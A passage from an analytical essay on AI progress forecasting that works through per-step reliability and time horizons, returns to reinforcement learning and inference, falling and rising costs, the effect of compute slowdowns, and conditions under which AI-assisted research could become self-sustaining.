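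The paper's spending figures are better evidence for its case. If progress was steady while research spending rose nearly fivefold, research productivity fell. But the figures come largely from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in private companies, so they may not measure research well.

### Small gains per step and longer tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason not to read too much into shrinking gains. Many valuable tasks require a long series of steps, and a small improvement on each step can let a model complete a much longer series.

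Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors are independent of each other, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then p^t. The number of steps at which this chance falls to *s* is

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the task length H at which a model has a 50% chance of success is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases H to about 693 steps.

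| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

Each row adds a tenth as many points of accuracy as the row above, but the model can complete a task ten times longer. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete. For the time horizon to double every seven months, a model with 99% accuracy must therefore reach 99.5% after seven months and 99.75% after fourteen, which would look like stagnation on a short test.

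Halving the errors per step doubles the time horizon, but if errors fell only as fast as excess loss, one doubling would take 60,000 times the compute. Horizons have doubled with far less. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year. At the fivefold rate, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, effective compute grows about fivefold in seven months. If that was enough to halve the error rate, errors fell with an exponent of about 0.44, seven times the 0.063 for excess loss. Loss in predicting text is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model works through a long task.

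That comparison assumes independent errors, and Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show that this assumption often fails. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

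Part of the reason is that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a conversation's history, models did worse at turn 100 than after a correct history. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In real work, the formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a model never corrects its errors. A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors performs like one with 99.9% accuracy. Tremlett and Ord's thread also mentions an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure per minute of human working time falls as tasks get longer. Ord finds this analysis fairly convincing. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so the choice of formula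 matters a great deal for anyone who needs high reliability.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum each model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for the fivefold difference in length. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

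### Returns to reinforcement learning

Developers now also use a great deal of compute outside pretraining, on reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Inference is running a finished model, and reasoning models use much more compute for this than other models.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers must use 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning.

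Unlike AIME scores, odds have no ceiling, and Ord's result also holds when measured in odds. The extra inference raised the odds of a right answer 16-fold, while the extra training raised them about fourfold. Matching the inference gain would take two fourfold gains from training, so training compute would have to grow 100-fold twice, or 10,000-fold.

He attributes the large recent gains to developers starting with so little reinforcement learning compute that they could multiply it many times over. In early 2026 he expected it to grow about another tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold more after that. By his ratio, those two increases together would provide only as much gain as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

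Ord expects the contribution of compute to AI progress to roughly halve, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He acknowledges that developers may find a new way to turn compute into capability, just as chipmakers repeatedly found new ways to sustain Moore's law. This makes his forecast hard to test, because continued progress on trend could mean either that he was wrong about the existing methods or that developers found a new one.

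Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, but questions Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In another study, at much smaller scale, one method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from extra compute as another. If better methods doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, a gain that took 10,000 times the compute would take only 100 times. Ord's ratio therefore describes OpenAI's first reasoning models well enough but is weak evidence about later ones.

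### The price of a fixed score and the price of a record

More inference raises the cost of every answer, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its customers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell among the models that offered the best value at the time. It combines the prices companies charged for running models between April 2024 and November 2025 with records of how much text each model read and wrote during a benchmark.

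| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4- to 11.5-fold |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3- to 25.9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7- to 32-fold |

The programming estimate comes from only 13 observations, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. The other two estimates are more certain. After accounting for competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms.

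Over the same period, running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price per unit of inference falls tenfold but the new record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some of the progress at the frontier came from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer among the best-value models rose 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold at a fixed cost per run. Holding cost fixed lengthens the doubling time from about six months to twelve. In mathematics, the doubling time lengthens much less, from 3.2 months to 3.8. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without making each answer longer.

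This division of progress is rough. Controlling for cost did not change the trend among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. Expensive models also tend to differ from cheap ones in other ways, so the statistics can't show that the extra spending caused the better scores.

### Whether high costs last

Rising costs are not a problem if the work is worth more too. A person also takes longer over a larger project and costs more. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Ord read these hourly costs from a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grows as it uses more inference.

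At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They became much more expensive near the longest tasks they could handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

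Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in inference. He had data on only a few models, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that some of the growth in cost is harmless. It attributes a gain to extra inference only if the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same low share of the human price, AI labour has not become less competitive. Ord's hourly costs use much the same standard, so the dispute is largely about whether new models extend the range of tasks they can do cheaply or only the range they can do at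 high cost, and his chart shows both.

Epoch AI argues that even high costs fall quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, or fragments of text, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Because each token cost more, the cost of the whole run fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

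Ord's analysis doesn't capture this because he compared models that were among the best when they came out. But Epoch AI also gives reasons the price fall might slow or be less useful than it looks. Small models may be unable to match large ones on long, varied tasks, however well developers train them. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

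The two positions have different consequences for doubling times. If every new ability costs 100 times too much when it first appears, and prices fall tenfold a year, each ability becomes affordable two years later. Because this delay is constant, affordable capability doubles as fast as record capability.

The doubling time of affordable capability lengthens only if the starting price keeps rising relative to the value of the work. If that ratio triples every year and prices fall tenfold a year, the delay between an ability first appearing and becoming affordable grows by ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48 years, each year. Abilities that first appear a year apart then become affordable about a year and a half apart. A four-month doubling time in METR's headline results would mean about six months for work customers can afford, or nearly seven if prices fell only fivefold a year.

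## From slower input growth to longer doubling times

A model's capabilities depend on effective compute, so the doubling time of capabilities can lengthen if the number of chips grows more slowly or algorithms improve more slowly. The size of the effect depends on how much each contributes and on whether a slowdown in one causes a slowdown in the other. In the time-horizon model from Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, because training runs and the experiments behind better algorithms use the same computing budget.

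### From compute to time horizon

In the first of the model's two equations, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, *C* · *A*, where *C* is training compute. The second is the growth equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. The parameter η (eta) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

1. The growth rates of compute and efficiency add, so the horizon grows at g_Y = η · (g_C + g_A).
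2. In balanced growth, efficiency grows at *r* times the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the rate g_C, which gives g_Y = η · (1 + r) · g_C.
4. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. With a constant *r*, η must then have been constant too.
5. If η and *r* keep their past values, horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth. Halving one halves the other.

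The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut their spending if it doesn't bring in revenue, and expects that progress would then depend more on algorithms. In this model, algorithms can't make up the difference, because a developer that buys fewer chips also runs fewer experiments.

### The test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether η is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. The models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so differences in horizon should reflect compute alone. If η is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of compute, with the same slope in both families.

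The horizon estimates are rough. The researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does.

A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the largest models did worse than the slope predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama models on the same text whether they had 8 billion parameters or 405 billion, so the largest had too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and R² rose to 0.949.

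The slope was about 0.454, so the horizon doubles when effective compute rises 4.6-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimated a return to research of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which together with this slope gives η · (1 + r) = 0.89. The horizon should therefore grow slightly more slowly than compute. This is reasonably close to OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

That is still weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s. There are only two families, and any other theory with a constant η would pass the same test. Some of the levelling-off also remained after the adjustment. A curve in which η falls as compute grows fits slightly better (R² = 0.972), as expected of a more flexible formula. With the curve, a compute slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two years with the line.

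### The forecast and its spending path

To estimate past compute, the researchers used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending. For future compute, they used OpenAI's projection to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and then held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

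On the old trend, with a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. The slowdown delays this to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for milestones that require higher reliability. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length, and more of them fall in the slow period. If the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone six doublings away arrives 18 months late, and one nine doublings away arrives 39 months late.

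Later reports raised OpenAI's projected spending. This would remove the slowdown only if spending also grew faster after 2028, because the model uses growth in compute rather than its level. If OpenAI spent double its earlier projection in every future year, the horizon would gain roughly one extra doubling and then grow no faster than before.

### Splitting a four-month doubling time

Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, faster than the trend behind the 2033 forecast. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, which is a continuous growth rate of 2.48. Compute contributes 56% of that rate and algorithmic efficiency 44%. If η stays constant, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the total growth rate.

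| Change in yearly growth | Growth rate of effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.48 | 4.0 months |
| Efficiency growth halves | 1.94 | 5.1 months |
| Efficiency growth stops | 1.39 | 7.2 months |
| Training compute growth halves | 1.79 | 5.5 months |
| Training compute growth stops | 1.10 | 9.0 months |
| Both halve | 1.24 | 8.0 months |

Even if researchers stopped finding better algorithms, the doubling time would rise only to about where it was before 2024, as long as developers kept multiplying their training compute. Diminishing returns to research therefore can't by themselves bring progress close to a halt, and a long slowdown also requires slower growth in chips.

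The split depends on an uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues rearrange step 1 to estimate this progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the doubling time without algorithmic progress would be 5.9 months at the low end of that interval and 14 months at the high end.

The case in which training compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving is the least certain, because some methods help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Under this formula, progress eventually stops once developers stop adding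 compute, even if researchers keep improving efficiency.

They also give a reason why the true effect may be milder. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, and we can't tell from past data how many such methods exist.

### Slowdowns that arrive in stages

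Growth in training compute can slow without experiments slowing too. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said that training compute had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because developers were making training runs longer. Edelman expected runs to stop getting longer, since developers who start later can use better chips and algorithms, and a very long run delays the product. Without longer runs, she estimated that training compute would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year.

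Shorter runs don't reduce the compute available for experiments. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.75-fold a year while efficiency kept tripling, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 5.1 months. The proportional rule would give 6.4 months, because it assumes that experiments slow down as well.

A general slowdown in chip purchases would also take time to reach its full effect. In the example where growth in both inputs eventually halves, growth in training compute slows first, and the doubling time rises to 5.5 months. It then rises gradually towards 8 months as weaker growth in experiments slows algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues leave this adjustment out because they expect it to be half complete within months. But if compute only doubles each year, half the adjustment takes one year with λ = 1, and more than two and a half years with the λ of 0.39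 estimated for chess software.

Longer construction times could slow compute growth even if investors stay enthusiastic. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argues that investors would rather fund a series of tenfold increases, and check the returns after each one, than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. Bigger projects take longer to build, so investors must wait longer between checks. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold a year if each step takes three. Under the proportional rule, that change alone would make doubling times 50% longer.

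### Faster horizons without faster compute

The speed-up since 2024 is a problem for the model. If η and *r* were constant, the fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four would have required compute's exponential growth rate to rise by three quarters, from fourfold growth a year to 11-fold.

There is no sign of such an acceleration. Edelman thought in 2025 that training compute was probably already growing more slowly than fivefold a year. She pointed out that xAI made Grok 4 by giving Grok 3 further reinforcement learning, which used less compute than Grok 3's original training. World chip capacity and OpenAI's compute budget have also grown far more slowly than 11-fold a year. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, but for growth to have reached that rate, outsiders would have to have missed a very large acceleration.

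Something else in the equation must therefore have changed, possibly the growth rate of efficiency. With η at 0.454 and compute growing fourfold a year, a four-month doubling time would require efficiency to grow 24-fold a year. Ho's best guess of tenfold would give a doubling time of five months, so faster algorithmic progress could explain most of the change even if η stayed the same. But efficiency would then have grown much faster relative to compute than the model predicts with a return to research of 0.95.

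The other possibility is that η rose. In the fourfold-and-threefold example, it would have to be 0.84, nearly twice the slope in the Llama and Qwen data. Those models came out before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which may have lengthened horizons beyond what pretraining alone did.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost, doubling times could return to seven months even with no slowdown in compute. If algorithms now improve faster for some lasting reason, such as AI systems helping with research, the new starting point is four months. Halving the growth of both inputs would then lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, instead of from seven to 14. The 2033 date is therefore probably too late, at least for the spending path the forecast assumed. The prediction that slower compute growth lengthens doubling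 times has not really been tested.

### Adding researchers to the model

Leaving out human researchers makes little difference. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add OpenAI's staff, which they assume grew 1.6-fold a year, and let it keep growing while compute growth halves. Horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%. They give staff two thirds of the weight in research effort, while Ho and Whitfill gave that weight to compute. Swapping the weights would bring the fall slightly closer to 50%.

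AI researchers could have a much larger effect, since their number can grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. If they kept total research effort growing at its old rate despite the shortage of chips, algorithmic progress would not slow. Halving the growth of training compute would then lengthen the four-month doubling time to 5.5 months instead of eight. The model excludes this case by assumption.

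### Running out of GDP

Money could limit compute for much longer than construction does. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, is preparing a paper called *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, summarise its argument that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for continued growth in AI research. Steady capability growth has needed exponential growth in spending. Spending that grows faster than the economy takes a rising share of it, and that share can't rise forever, so extending the capability trend in a straight line eventually assumes more spending than the economy can support.

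AI already takes a noticeable share of American GDP. According to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*, capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and consensus forecasts put it at about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. If the share instead doubled every year from 3% in 2027, it would reach 48% in 2031.

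Financing may become difficult well before that. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports an estimate by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that spending on the American AI buildout will average 3.6% of GDP between 2025 and 2032. Spending on railways averaged 2.2% between 1870 and 1890. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had $187 billion of operating cash flow left after capital spending in 2025. In 2026, they expect to spend $93 billion more than their operations bring in, so the growth of compute increasingly depends on outside lenders and investors.

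Suppose AI spending stays at a constant share of GDP, the economy grows by 2% a year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. Compute would then eventually grow only 1.33-fold a year. If the doubling time is four months when compute grows fourfold a year, it would rise to almost 20 months under the proportional rule. Lengthening the horizon from one working day to about one working year requires eight doublings, which would take 13 years instead of less than three.

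AI could speed up economic growth, but growth would have to be extraordinary to replace the rise in AI's share of spending. The speakers on Epoch AI's podcast thought that growth of 10% a year by 2035 was possible. In this example, that would shorten the doubling time only from 20 months to about 15 and a half, because compute would still grow just 1.43-fold a year. Cheaper computing or better algorithms that don't need more experiments would help more.

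### Harder ideas and easier doublings

All these calculations assume that each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute, but later doublings may be easier. A person who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. An AI system that could do these things reliably might have no natural limit on the length of tasks it could complete.

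In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, better algorithms become harder to find, which slows growth in effective compute, but each doubling of the time horizon also needs less of that growth than the one before. Doubling times can therefore shorten even while research productivity falls.

The next table returns to a system with a horizon of one working day and a doubling time of four months. It shows how long the system would take to reach a horizon of one working year if each doubling needed 10% less growth in effective compute than the one before, the same amount, or 10% more. The 10% figure is invented, and growth is measured in logarithmic units.

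| Effective compute needed for each doubling | Time to one working year, inputs as before | Time if input growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 23 months | 46 months |
| The same | 32 months | 64 months |
| 10% more than the last | 46 months | 91 months |

If each doubling is easier than the last, halving input growth still doubles the total time, but the slowdown doesn't last. The first doubling takes eight months, and the eighth takes less than four. Someone who saw only the first year would conclude that progress had slowed for good. The levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that doublings get harder instead, but those models had horizons far shorter than a working day, so they may be weak evidence about projects that last months.

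*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how countries could verify limits on AI development, models a different source of acceleration. Its model covers the period from an "Automated Coder" to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Improving AI systems also increase the progress made with the same compute, up to tenfold by the end of the period. If half of all compute goes to research, the period lasts 18 months.

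Solving the paper's equation with slower compute growth shows how much the result depends on that tenfold gain. The last column below shows the results without the gain but with the same starting pace.

| Growth in compute | Length of the period with the tenfold gain | Length without the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Doubles every year | 22 months | 42 months |
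| Stops | 32 months | 81 months |

Halving compute growth lengthens the period by a quarter if AI systems make research more productive, and by two fifths if they don't. The tenfold gain was chosen as part of the paper's calibration, so these dates are no more reliable than that choice. The gain shortens the period by one year if compute keeps doubling every six months, and by four years if compute stops growing.

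## When AI systems do part of the research

AI systems that do research could offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better algorithms give a laboratory more or better AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further. If this feedback is strong enough, doubling times can keep shortening even after the laboratory stops hiring people and buying chips.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

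The threshold of 1 for the return to research, *r*, applies when AI systems do all the research. People still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Write *u* for the proportional gain in research effort when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *m* for the points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*. Progress accelerates by itself if

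r · u · m > 1

The condition follows from the growth equation.

1. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. The ECI score then rises by *m*/100 points.
2. The better AI systems raise research effort by u · m percent.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ · u · m percent.
4. Ideas are now harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent.
5. Growth therefore speeds up if λ · u · m is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition, since *r* is λ/β.

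Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 and *m* at 6.5, the slope they use for training compute. The research gain *u* must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. At that threshold, one more ECI point increases research by about 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient and adds another point.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the product is 0.5 and training compute stays fixed, efficiency grows twice as fast in the long run as it would from growth in human researchers and experimental compute alone, so its doubling time is half as long. But if slower hiring and chip supply halve the growth of those inputs, efficiency growth eventually halves too, just as it would without feedback.

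### Comparing the threshold with recent gains

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

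Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback has been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or only 2% to 4% per point. The table shows the product *r* · *u* · *m* for each uplift at three values of *r*. The lowest *r* is the estimate for the Stockfish chess engine, and the highest is the estimate for language models.

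| Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Product with 1.4-fold uplift | Product with 2-fold uplift | Product with 4-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 18.5% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.89 | 8% | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

Only the highest return combined with the highest uplift passes the test. With the METR survey's upper figure, *r* would have to be about 3.6 to pass, well above the central estimates for any field of AI.

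The feedback could still slow the growth in doubling times. If λ and β are both 1 and a laboratory stops adding people and chips, the doubling time of efficiency lengthens each year by 8.3 months without feedback, about six months with the twofold uplift, and 3.6 months with the fourfold uplift.

These averages may also understate the current strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues expect *u* to rise as AI improves, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity only 1.4-fold and the last eight raised it from 1.4-fold to fourfold, the recent gain would be 13% per point, close to the threshold.

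When staff become more productive, total research effort rises by less than their productivity does, because effort also includes computing power. If labour makes up a third of effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

Spending data offer another way to estimate *u*. Cunningham and colleagues show that it should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the proportional increase in copies that one ECI point is worth. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At 30% and with *r* at 1, AI researchers would have to take up about half of a laboratory's research spending for progress to become self-sustaining. At 15%, even spending the whole research budget on them would not quite be enough. The actual share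 is unknown but probably still low.

### Measuring the help that researchers get

Self-reported productivity is a weak basis for any of these figures, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken them without AI. Other measures avoid this guess but don't measure research progress directly. Anthropic has said that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the increase in useful research may have been much smaller.

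Tests of judgement show smaller gains. When Anthropic compared AI systems with its researchers on choosing the next step in a project, Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did better 64% of the time in April 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models usually beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Only four of 18 people Anthropic surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the software around it.

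*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* by Benjamin Jones (2025) helps explain why such results can differ so much. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. A survey about coding mostly measures AI's productivity at the tasks it performs.

Anthropic has since tried to measure the first. As Tadepalli describes, its researchers sorted the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

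If Claude took over 26% of the work and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much, which is near the bottom of the METR survey's range. The true gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller because people spend time supervising it. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the feedback is strengthening quickly, even if it is still modest.

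### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

In the standard growth equation, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of this work that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much of it they do per unit of computing power. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

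Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 1,000. If AI systems learn to do more kinds of task but become no more efficient, the laboratory can never do more research than 2,000 people could, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

Efficiency alone isn't enough either. If AI systems can do half the work at almost no cost, people must still do the other half. When research needs every task in fixed proportions, total output can at most double. In Tadepalli's baseline, extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage on others, which raises the limit to about sixfold.

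Each condition has its own return, which must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of laboratory staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. Half the weight in the 0.92 goes to a study of falling prices for running open models, because the relevant efficiency is that of running a finished model. The other half goes to three studies of training.

This result is sensitive to choices about the data. One of the training studies puts progress at only 0.09 a year because it excludes gains that depend on scale. Dropping that study and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the return to about 1.26. Including experimental compute in research effort would lower it to 0.80.

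The return for capability takes a few more steps.

1. Tadepalli uses the time that people took on METR's tasks to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles.
2. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.
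3. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software, since an acceleration on fixed compute can't rely on more chips.
4. At that pace, software improvements alone cut the human share of the work by about two thirds a year. Dividing this rate of decline by the growth rate of staff, and adjusting for how far tasks can make up for one another, gives a return of 3.45.

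The high return for capability depends on extrapolating from short tasks. Only 15 of the timed tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5, whereas research projects can last months. If Tadepalli fits the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work and the return falls to 1.4. If research tasks must also be done in fixed proportions, the return is about 0.5.

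To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, not to represent how likely each value is, so the 49% isn't the probability that self-sustaining acceleration will happen. A different choice of studies would change the percentage even without new evidence about AI. The data also describe past development, and the calculation assumes that the model is right. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could make acceleration harder. It also leaves out full automation and counts better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain, though either could make acceleration easier.

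A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. A reliable measurement of efficiency progress at the leading laboratories would therefore do more to answer the question than better data on all the other inputs combined.

### Exhausting the improvements within reach

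Both calculations assume that better AI keeps adding to research at a steady rate. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue that AI agents (systems that work on their own) may instead produce a series of one-time gains. They compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree.

Suppose a program has 100 improvements left to find, and an AI agent can find only 20 of them. The agent might find 10 with the first $1,000 spent on it, five with the next $1,000, and two or three with the $1,000 after that. Human researchers work more slowly but can find all 100. In this model, a second agent of the same kind is worth much less than a second person, because it can find only the same 20 improvements as the first.

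When a laboratory starts using a new agent, progress speeds up until the agent has found most of the improvements it can. People then continue from a better starting point but at their old proportional rate. Doubling times shorten for a while, return to their previous length, and shorten again when a more capable agent arrives. Frequent model releases could make these separate jumps look like one smooth acceleration.

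The jumps become self-sustaining only if each generation of agents finds enough to improve the next by more than the previous improvement. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just too hard for current agents to find, which no one knows.

In two early examples, AI systems found small improvements. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut about 11% from the training time needed to match GPT-2. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two changes from AI systems each saved about 1% of the training time, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, saved 21%.

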